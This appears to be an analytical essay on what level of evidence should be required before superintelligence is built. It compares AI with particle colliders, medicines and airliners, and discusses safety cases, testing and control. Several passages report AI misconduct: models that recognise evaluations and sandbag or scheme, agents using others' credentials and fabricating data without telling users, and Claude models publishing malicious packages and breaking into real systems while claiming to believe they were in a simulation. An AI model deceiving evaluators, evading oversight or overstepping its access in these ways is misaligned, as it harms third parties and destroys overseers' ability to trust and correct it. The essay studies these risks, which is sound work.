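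Ellis and colleagues acknowledged a gap in this argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might fly through the Earth, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. They answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones, and these stars still exist. They found "no basis for any conceivable threat". However, four of these five reviewers worked at CERN, and Kent had recommended involving experts with no stake in the experiments.

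People have asked for confidence before the first use of a technology, and physicists have been able to supply much of it. The requirement didn't stop the bomb test or the colliders. The objection about first attempts therefore fails, because a first attempt that could kill everyone needs stronger evidence of safety than one that could kill a few hundred people.

### Building something in order to test it

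Dean Ball objects that the demand would prevent the research needed to satisfy it. He told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating, so researchers have to build it "to some extent" and study it in a constrained setting. If the law prohibits developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, they may never have the evidence they need to agree.

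Ball also saw problems with making an exception. If only an approved group could do the research, it would have a monopoly and might become a global government cartel, which he thought could also be dangerous. He expected that in practice a ban would allow the next generation of models and forbid the one after that, because legislators would struggle to define superintelligence.

The same problem arises with medicines. A company can't sell a drug until it knows how the drug affects people, and it can't learn that without giving the drug to people. The law solves this by allowing trials before approval. Researchers usually start with cells and animals, then give the drug to a small group of volunteers, and move on to larger groups only if the results are good. By the time many people are taking the drug, there is much better evidence about its effects.

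Tegmark recommended clinical trials as a model for AI in his debate with Ball. He also mentioned laboratories that study dangerous germs, which have four biosafety levels and need advance approval for some experiments. Scientists in these laboratories can research a virus that nobody would allow them to release.

The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't mention trials, but a strict reading of "prohibition on the development" could rule out the final trials. Under Zvi Mowshowitz's narrower reading, researchers could still learn what they can from weaker systems.

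Physicists did something similar with colliders. RHIC's measurements fitted a simple model of how many particles of each kind a collision produces. Ellis and colleagues used that model to predict that the LHC would be even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets, if they exist at all. Kent thought Brookhaven could have been more careful with RHIC itself by doing more theoretical work, and perhaps some tentative experiments, before running it at full power.

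Proceeding in stages helps less if the last stage is irreversible. After a trial with 3,000 patients, a regulator might let millions of people take a drug, but doctors can stop prescribing it if a rare side effect appears. Nobody could withdraw a superintelligence that had escaped human control. The earlier stages would therefore have to provide enough evidence to justify the last one, which they can do only if the final system is similar enough to the earlier ones.

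Suppose thorough testing has made researchers practically certain that a series of weaker systems is safe. If there is a 5% chance that the superintelligence differs from those systems in some important way, and a 10% chance that such a difference would cause a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe is still 0.5%. Testing the weaker systems for longer would not reduce it.

Developers could make each new system only slightly more capable than the last, in the hope that problems will appear gradually, while people can still correct them. This works badly if a system behaves well only until it is so powerful that people can't stop it.

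Ball's argument shows that a sensible prohibition would have to allow some building and specify who may do it and under what conditions. It doesn't show that the high-confidence standard proves too much, because the same reasoning would count against drug regulation, and regulators do approve drugs. If nobody could ever justify the last stage, the problem would be specific to superintelligence and wouldn't affect airliners or medicines.

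### When the safety argument is wrong

Another way to repair the objection is to argue that nobody can justify a very low probability for anything new, since people make mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters. When scientists calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they assume that their own argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then

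P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound.

Suppose scientists calculate a risk of one in a billion. Their argument looks very solid, and there is only a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. Even if it does, the chance of a catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The overall risk is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

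This is just over one in a million, or about a thousand times what the scientists calculated. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of how often scientific arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The mistakes can come at several levels:

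- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
- **Model.** The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that one of its ingredients, lithium-7, would contribute nothing.
- **Theory.** In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't know that radioactivity heats it from within.

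Castle Bravo is especially worrying because the scientists were experts who knew the stakes were high. Nielsen is glad their mistake was about lithium, because if they had been wrong about nitrogen, the bomb could have ignited the atmosphere.

The safety reviews for RHIC contained mistakes too. Arnon Dar and colleagues used an argument with about 30 steps to show that the risk from strangelets was below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error. They also wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this didn't follow, because at a risk of two in a billion a year, RHIC would probably destroy the Earth within that time.

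In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a subtler flaw. The reviewers had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such disasters are rare. But even if disasters were common, anyone alive to ask the question would be on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

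A critic can now argue as follows:

1. Any argument that a new technology is safe has a chance of perhaps one in a thousand of being wrong.
2. So nobody can show that the risk of extinction from anything new is below one in 100 million.
3. So anyone who demands that level of safety, as Stuart Russell does, would have to forbid everything new.

Ord and colleagues discuss a version of this worry, that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. They reply that a falling pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so the world seems just as likely to end if you don't drop it. The same goes for most new technologies. If a company's argument that its new toaster is safe is wrong, somebody may get an electric shock, but the chance of human extinction doesn't go up. Line 2 therefore follows from line 1 only if there is some specific way the technology could cause a global catastrophe.

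*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the related problem that if even tiny probabilities matter when the harm is large enough, people could block almost anything by claiming it might cause a large enough disaster. Its reply is that the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". This is a good reason to take the danger from superintelligence seriously, but it doesn't solve the problem for the LHC, where the specific ways it might have destroyed the Earth were all extremely improbable.

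The formula also lowers the estimates of confident pessimists. Suppose someone calculates a 99% chance that superintelligence will kill everyone, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is only 10%. The overall risk is then about 90%. That still far exceeds any limit in this debate, whereas the same 10% doubt about an estimate of one in a billion could push the risk above a limit it would otherwise meet.

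### Whether Russell's limit would have forbidden the LHC

Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC's reviewers, once spoke of a probability of disaster below 10^-40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The formula shows that such a number isn't enough to establish safety, because the argument behind it may be flawed. With a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw in the safety case, the LHC met the looser of Russell's limits, one in 100 million a year, only if the chance of disaster given such a flaw was below one in 10,000 a year.

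Ord and colleagues thought that hardly anyone had a good idea of this second probability. Using a looser limit of 1,000 expected deaths, they found that it would have to be below 0.15%, and they considered even that too bold to assume without a substantial argument. They wanted people from several disciplines to do more work before the LHC started.

However, there are two reasons to think the LHC could have passed. First, the case for its safety didn't depend on a single argument. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate almost immediately. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped charged ones made by cosmic rays. If they somehow lost their charge, the survival of dense stars would still show they were harmless. If each argument had a one in a thousand chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three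 failing would be one in a billion.

The arguments are not fully independent, since one misunderstanding of basic physics could undermine several at once. Kent made the same point about the arguments for RHIC. If the chance of such a shared mistake were one in 100,000, and the chance of disaster given that mistake were one in a thousand, the risk would be one in 100 million, which is Russell's looser limit.

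The other reason is that a flaw in a safety argument doesn't create a danger. Jaffe and colleagues observed that the assumptions critics used to undermine the evidence from cosmic rays would not make RHIC more likely to produce dangerous strangelets. For RHIC to be dangerous, physicists would still have to be wrong about several separate parts of physics, and wrong in specific ways.

So Russell's limit wouldn't necessarily have forbidden the LHC, but might have delayed it while physicists looked for better arguments. Kent would have accepted that delay. His earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described even a one in a million chance of error as "alarmingly high" when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe.

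Kent also thought physicists had been using far too loose a limit on risk. Dar and colleagues' main result allowed a risk of up to two in 100 million over RHIC's ten years. With six billion people on Earth, that meant up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted any government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. With today's population of about eight billion, a risk of one in 100 million a year means about 80 expected deaths a year.

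Kent looked at British rules for radioactive waste, which wouldn't accept more than a one-in-a-million annual risk of an accident killing about five people. Scaling this to the world's population gives an extinction limit of about 10^-15 a year, at least a million times stricter than Russell's. Counting future generations as well lowered it to about 10^-22.

The objection is much stronger against limits like these. If the case for the LHC's safety has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, meeting a limit of 10^-15 would require showing that the risk is below one in 100 billion even if the case is flawed, and nobody knows how to show that. Ordinary activities might also fail to meet such a limit. An intercontinental flight could carry the first passenger with a devastating new disease, and nobody could show that all the world's flights together add less than 10^-15 a year to the risk of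 extinction.

In response to the charge that his limits would stop progress, Kent asked for specific examples. He agreed that people would have to reconsider a policy that proved impossible to apply consistently. Flights seem a plausible example, although he could reply that their benefits justify the risk.

Some physicists preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent put that natural risk at between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year, the same as Russell's range. Kent didn't find the test convincing, because an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse the deaths by pointing out that many more people die of natural causes. But the comparison shows that Russell's limit isn't absurdly strict, since humanity has always lived with a risk of about that size.

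### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that a superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing, so anyone deciding whether to build one has to consider the danger of not building it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. If surgeons refused to operate until the risk of death was below one in 100 million, they would hardly operate on anyone, and many patients whom surgery might have saved would die.

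Bostrom starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

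which is true for any risk below about 97%. If a superintelligence could add only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In many cases he recommends developing it quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

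A simple calculation shows why the delays are so short. If life expectancy is 40 years and the chance of dying is the same every year, 2.5% of people die each year. Suppose the risk from superintelligence is 20%, and a year of research would reduce it by a tenth, to 18%. Waiting a year then raises people's chance of surviving the launch by two percentage points. But 2.5% of them would die in the meantime and lose an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of about two percentage points. The gain and the loss cancel out at a risk of 20%, and below that the loss is larger. If research halved the risk every year, they would cancel out at about 5%.

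These figures are millions of times higher than Russell's limit. They also depend heavily on the assumed death rate. Only about 0.8% of the world's population now dies each year, and using that rate would lower the break-even point from 20% to about 7%, at least for short delays. One reader also complained that Bostrom hardly considers how likely doctors are to extend people's lives without superintelligence, in which case fewer people would die during a delay.

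In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Bostrom is more cautious about what his paper shows. It considers only the interests of people who are already alive, and he wrote in the online discussion that he would not argue that this is the correct point of view. He also warns in his preface to the online version that the best timing overall depends on other important factors.

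Including future generations changes the answer. Kent estimated that about 10^17 people could live on Earth over the next billion years. A year's delay would mean about 62 million deaths that a superintelligence might have prevented. If future lives count as much as present ones, the delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about six in ten billion. Someone who accepts these figures would want to wait until the risk was close to Russell's limits, provided research kept reducing it and nothing else was likely to wipe out humanity first. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

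But something else might wipe out humanity while it waits for superintelligence to become safer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity. Suppose the other risks of extinction add up to 1 in 1,000 a year, and a year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk from superintelligence. Waiting makes extinction less likely only while the risk from superintelligence is above about 1%, because a tenth of 1% is 1 in 1,000. If the other risks were only 1 in 1,000 a century, it would be worth waiting until the risk from superintelligence fell to about 1 in 10,000.

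The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient chooses whether to have the operation and is the only one who dies if it goes wrong. A company that launched a superintelligence would take that risk for everyone, including children with most of their lives ahead of them and people who would rather keep the life they have. Kent's point about asteroids applies here too, since people don't normally think that unavoidable natural risks justify imposing avoidable ones on others.

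The harm caused by waiting is a serious objection to any fixed risk limit that ignores benefits, including Russell's. Defenders of such a limit must explain why it should stay the same whether superintelligence would save millions of lives a year or none. The objection is much weaker against the high-confidence standard, which requires a stated level of risk but allows that level to depend on the benefits, as it does for medicines.

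Bostrom's approach also needs reliable estimates of the risk and of how fast research is reducing it. Someone willing to accept a 5% risk still needs good evidence that the risk is no higher than that. If a developer launched a superintelligence because it thought the risk was 5% when the evidence pointed to 50%, it would have launched too early even by Bostrom's reasoning.

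## Whether high confidence is out of reach for superintelligence

Airliners and medicines meet the high-confidence standard, so demanding it of superintelligence would not forbid them. But some advocates of a halt think that superintelligence can never meet it, in which case waiting until someone shows that it is safe would mean waiting for ever. Their argument has two premises:

1. Nobody should build superintelligence unless it meets standard S.
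2. Superintelligence cannot meet standard S.
3. So nobody should build superintelligence.

The argument is valid as long as S stands for the same standard in both premises. How convincing each premise is depends on the standard:

| Standard S | Premise 1: nobody should build superintelligence unless it meets S | Premise 2: superintelligence cannot meet S |
|---|---|---|
| Proof standard | Weak. A rule that requires certainty would also forbid airliners, vaccines and new governments. | Strong. A proof covers only a model of the world, and nobody can be certain that the model is right. |
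| High-confidence standard | Strong. Regulators already require this of machines that could do far less harm. | Unsettled. It needs evidence about superintelligence in particular. |

The argument looks stronger than it is if someone defends premise 1 using the standard of high confidence and premise 2 using the standard of proof. For example, a landlord might say that tenants must show they can pay the rent, then add that nobody can show this because anyone might lose their job. Both statements are plausible, but the second uses "show" in a much stricter sense, so together they give the landlord no good reason to leave the flat empty.

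### From "probabilistic" to "no solution"

Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, made a similar slide in the Scientific American opinion article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. Hunt drew on the work of Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that only 100% safe AI is good enough and had argued that people cannot fully understand AI systems or predict what they will do. Hunt concluded that there is "no solution" to the problem of controlling AI, because any solution will be "only probabilistic, not airtight".

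Hunt, then, used "solution" to mean a perfect one. Engineers have no solution to plane crashes in that sense either. If Hunt had written that nobody can make superintelligence completely safe, readers would have wanted to know how close developers could get. "No solution" suggests that they can't get close, which doesn't follow from Yampolskiy's results.

Hunt's reason for rejecting anything less than perfection was that a superintelligence would exploit "any tiny hole, no matter how small". This is a good reason not to rely on nearly secure containment for a hostile superintelligence. But developers might instead have good evidence that the AI doesn't want to escape. If they are justifiably 99.9999% confident of this, their solution is still only probabilistic, but the AI will look for a hole only in the one-in-a-million case where they are wrong.

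When Hunt asked Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, about the need for perfection, Leike answered that "there is no 'perfect' in the real world". He said a solution can be good enough or not good enough, and how good it must be depends on how the technology develops. This is the high-confidence standard, but Leike did not state an acceptable level of risk.

Yampolskiy told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to 2%. Hunt thought it would be more like one in a trillion to two in a trillion. If either estimate were right, superintelligence would fail any reasonable high-confidence standard, and even the loosest limit in Nick Bostrom's calculations, a 97% risk of killing everyone. An argument based on these estimates would not need to demand perfection, but someone would have to justify the estimates, and no one can derive a probability just from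 the difficulty of predicting an AI's behaviour.

Hunt's final recommendation was more modest than "no solution" implies. He wanted a global pause on developing the most advanced models while people discussed how to make AI safe. That discussion makes more sense if nobody has found a solution yet than if none could ever exist.

### "Cannot" and "not yet"

The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its prohibition if scientists came to agree that superintelligence was safe, so it relies only on the claim that nobody has shown this yet. Defending a permanent ban on safety grounds requires the much stronger claim that nobody will ever be able to show it.

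In 1900 no engineer could have justified high confidence that a machine would fly 300 people across the Atlantic safely. That was a good reason not to carry passengers yet, but it didn't show that safe airliners were impossible. Showing that something can never be done requires an obstacle that no discovery could remove, such as the laws of physics that rule out perpetual motion. The best-known theorem about containing superintelligence doesn't establish such an obstacle to high confidence, because it doesn't rule out a method with an arbitrarily small error rate.

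The lack of a service record isn't a permanent obstacle either, because a good enough theory can justify confidence without one. The first superintelligence will have no predecessors of its own kind, but neither did the first atomic bomb, and physicists could still use theory to be confident that it would not ignite the atmosphere.

AI developers currently have no such theory. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* how the company trains a model to predict huge amounts of text and then finds out what it can do. He has called the result "an alien mind", and says its new abilities are hard to predict. He expects more transformative abilities soon, but doesn't know what they will be and warns that "we may not be testing for them today". An aircraft designer in that position would be asking for approval of a machine without knowing everything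 it could do.

### Tests that an AI can recognise

Unlike an aircraft wing, an AI system may recognise a test and change its behaviour, which makes good results harder to trust. OpenAI cannot put a model in every situation it might face, so its researchers rely on tests in narrower settings. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

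Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that an AI is hostile, and that a hostile AI would behave well whenever it recognised a test. If a hostile AI fails to recognise one test in 1,000 and misbehaves in those tests, its chance of passing 5,000 tests is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%. If the AI passes all 5,000, the researchers should therefore lower their estimate from 10% to about 1 in 1,300.

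But if a hostile AI fails to recognise only one test in a million, it has a 99.5% chance of passing them all, and the estimate should stay at almost 10%. More capable AIs will presumably make fewer such mistakes, so the same tests would provide less evidence as the systems became more dangerous.

Even encouraging results from Anthropic's recent models are hard to interpret. On an automated measure of misalignment, where lower is better, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much larger Claude Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Larger models may behave better, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautioned that models have also become more aware of being evaluated, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

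Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI studied models that often reasoned about a test's purpose and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still informative. However, those models had no known plan to deceive anyone, whereas a hostile superintelligence would have a strong reason to make its test results misleading.

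In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, based a policy proposal on this problem. It covers "long-term planning agents", AI systems that choose their actions to achieve goals far in the future. Such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, since people might interfere with its plans. The researchers argued that testing is unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent. They concluded that governments should not permit developers to build such agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to do so.

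*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, describes these as systems that "cannot be safely tested". A test is itself dangerous if it gives the agent a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, the agent may recognise that it is being tested.

Cohen and colleagues' argument does not depend on the proof standard. They object that test results would be weak evidence, which is a much more serious problem than falling short of certainty. But their conclusion also assumes that only testing could justify high confidence. That assumption is reasonable while researchers cannot reliably read an AI's goals from its internal workings, but they might eventually be able to.

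The proposal also covers a different set of systems from superintelligence. It would not cover a superintelligence that only answered questions and pursued no long-term goals, but it could prohibit an agent as too dangerous even if that agent did not outperform people at everything.

### What Anthropic's tests missed

Tests have already missed serious problems in systems much weaker than a superintelligence. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet.

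In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published three versions of a malicious program on PyPI, the public collection from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that it believed it was in a simulation.

In its first account, in July, Anthropic largely accepted that explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Its researchers then restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about doing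 harm.

The company admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried an exercise with signs of both simulation and reality and no legitimate solution. A safety case based on those audits would have left out a danger nobody had thought to test for, just as the first major study of reactor risk nearly left out fires. Anthropic also considers it an open research problem to design tests that give a representative picture of how an AI will behave in use.

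Even past incidents were difficult to find. The company's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed one of the four incidents. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

Some of the assessment's findings are more hopeful. The models kept to their assigned tasks, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. They were also running without the safeguards that the company puts on its public models. When researchers recreated the worst incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

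Anthropic has since added tests for this kind of behaviour. Developers can learn from failures as long as they survive them, so the incidents are better evidence that confidence is too low now than that it must stay low.

### Safety cases for AI

In 2024 researchers began working out how AI developers could write safety cases for their systems. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, identified four kinds of argument a developer could use:

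- **Inability:** the AI is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- **Control:** the AI might try to cause one, but safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the AI could cause one, but will behave as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** a credible AI adviser judges that the system is safe.

An argument from inability is easiest to make for a weak system, and it is hard to imagine it working for a superintelligence that people actually use. An argument from control becomes less convincing the more the AI outperforms the people and programs guarding it. An argument from trustworthiness requires evidence about what the AI is trying to do, and a deceptive AI could make its tests useless as evidence. Deference works only if people already have good reason to trust the adviser, so they would first need a safety case for it.

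In some sketches of safety cases the same year, Anthropic explored how the argument from inability fails. It imagined a model whose test results meant developers could no longer rule out that it could "sandbag", or do badly on purpose on tests for dangerous skills. A low score would then not show that the model lacked the skill. Anthropic thought this would create problems quite unlike those AI developers had faced before.

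*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) found "little clarity" about what safety cases for the most advanced AI would look like. Two years later, some of the basic work has yet to be done. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to look for weaknesses in one another's safety cases. OpenAI hopes to base its own cases largely on AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. These agents have already caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacements for lost data without telling the user.

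Developers have also begun publishing risk reports, but outsiders can check only part of what is in them. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 report that covers the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions and showed it a draft of an internal review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including the company's own tests and its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up.

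METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern if speed is part of the danger. Researchers at both organisations saw the full evidence and were still very uncertain about how to interpret it.

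Secrecy need not prevent a regulator from reaching high confidence, because the regulator can inspect confidential documents. But the Statement on Superintelligence asks for a broad scientific consensus, and most scientists can't properly judge evidence that a company has shown only to a few evaluators.

Zvi Mowshowitz finds developers' risk reports valuable, partly because they often reveal embarrassing or alarming things. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on thezvi, he doubts that a law could require such reports in a form that would be hard for an uncooperative company to game. Another worry, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, is that writing a safety case gets researchers into the habit of arguing that a model is safe. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case made a similar mistake.

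### Whether companies could make the case in time

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that companies would probably not manage to make strong safety cases if they soon built AI that beats the best human experts at virtually any task people can do on a computer. If companies built such AI within four years, he gave them less than a 20% chance of showing that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime was below about 0.25%.

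A limit of 0.25% on the total risk is very loose by the standards of some advocates of a halt. At the looser of Russell's limits, one in 100 million a year, the total risk would take about 250,000 years to reach that level.

Greenblatt saw two main obstacles. A company would have to protect its AI from theft by the best hackers of the most capable governments, even if those governments made stealing it a top priority. It would also have to deal with "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals while pretending to cooperate.

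He could imagine evidence that would lower his estimate of the chance of scheming to about 3%, but thought there was only about a 15% chance of finding evidence that good. Even 3% is 12 times his limit. Even if scheming were the only risk, the company would need safeguards that stopped a scheming AI at least 11 times out of 12, and good evidence that they would work.

Earlier AI systems could help with the research. Greenblatt supposed, optimistically, that a company would have one year with AI that tripled the pace of research and another with AI that made it ten times as fast. If delays and other difficulties wasted half the benefit, the company would gain about six extra years of research. But most of that gain would come from the more powerful AI, and the company would need to be confident that this AI was not sabotaging the work.

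He also doubted that companies would stop if they failed to make the case, because a pause of many years would leave them unable to compete. In many situations he didn't want the most careful company to stop by itself, since it could use its AI to reduce the danger from less careful ones. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes him as expecting a more lenient limit, such as 5%, to have effects on companies' behaviour that are "relatively small, especially for relatively less responsible companies".

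Much of this depends on the four-year deadline and on Greenblatt's own judgement of how likely scheming is, which he acknowledged others might not share. He was more hopeful about what would come afterwards. If people could make a strong case that the first AI able to replace nearly all human researchers was safe, that AI could do an enormous amount of work on the safety of its successors. His argument is a reason to allow more time, but it also suggests that companies will not take that time unless something makes all of them do so.

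### How far the risk could fall

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but thinks that with the right choices "we can make them very small".

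Amodei is surely right that the risk isn't fixed, but that doesn't establish how low it can go. Mowshowitz complains on his blog, thezvi, that Amodei mostly asserts that AI can be built safely, and wants him to make "a much better safety case". Amodei has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out in time that it had reached that point.

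Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has been much less reassuring about the present than Amodei. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that he was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

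Hubinger would be among the first to know if Anthropic had a convincing safety case for superintelligence, so his statement is strong evidence that it does not. But he and Amodei could both be right, because a company that lacks a plan today can still find one. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, told people to expect a permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment", but he did not rule out achieving it.

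Researchers might get better evidence if they invented a way to detect hostile goals by examining an AI's internal workings. They could test the method by deliberately training 1,000 models with hidden hostile goals, mixing them with ordinary models, and counting how many it found. If it found 999, and the researchers initially put the chance that a new AI was hostile at 10%, a clean result for that AI would lower their estimate to about 1 in 9,000.

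That would still be far from one in 100 million, and it would assume that accidental goals are as easy to find as ones researchers planted. A superintelligence might also hide its goals better than the models used to check the method. Researchers would have to combine the method with other evidence that has different weaknesses, as physicists did for the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody knows whether they could reach a low enough figure this way, but the arguments for pessimism don't show that they couldn't.

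Trying to reach high confidence in the safety of superintelligence would take time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for developers to improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. He had concluded that investing in that work was not enough by itself.

### Limits tied to safeguards

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds. Their proposal would also limit how much smarter than people AI may become, though the limit could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

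According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, the limit exists because humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. An AI could therefore have exactly the goals its developers intended and still exceed the limit.

OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor AI systems, which has become harder as models have grown more capable. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) also reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. This leaves premise 2 open, because it allows for the possibility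 that nobody can ever demonstrate the safeguards needed for the next step, in which case nobody takes it.

The thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next small piece of a text. In November OpenAI published the logarithm of its models' perplexity on the company's own code. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next piece rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities to appear at about 50%. He wants developers to commit to stopping at an agreed limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone.

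Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures in response. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed the idea of shared measures and cited "our uncertainties about alignment" as a reason to avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. But he thought perplexity would be a poor limit by itself, because it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and carry out tasks.

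Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, which IT之家 reports, illustrates the difficulty. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower figure means better prediction, while a higher capability score means a more capable model:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses improvements of this kind and proposed using it with other measurements. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that limiting the first stage of training might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways nobody intended. He suggested testing finished models' capabilities and ability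 to evade monitoring, placing outside auditors inside companies, and waiting a while before using a new model to build its successor.

Most of this exchange is about when a developer should have to demonstrate safety, rather than how strong the demonstration must be. The FAA's rules for aircraft systems cover both. OpenAI calls for "sufficient" safeguards and accepts that interpreting the standards will take "some degree of judgment". A company that reached the first threshold would know it had to stop and demonstrate safety, but not whether the remaining risk could be as high as one in 20 or had to be as low as one in 100 million.
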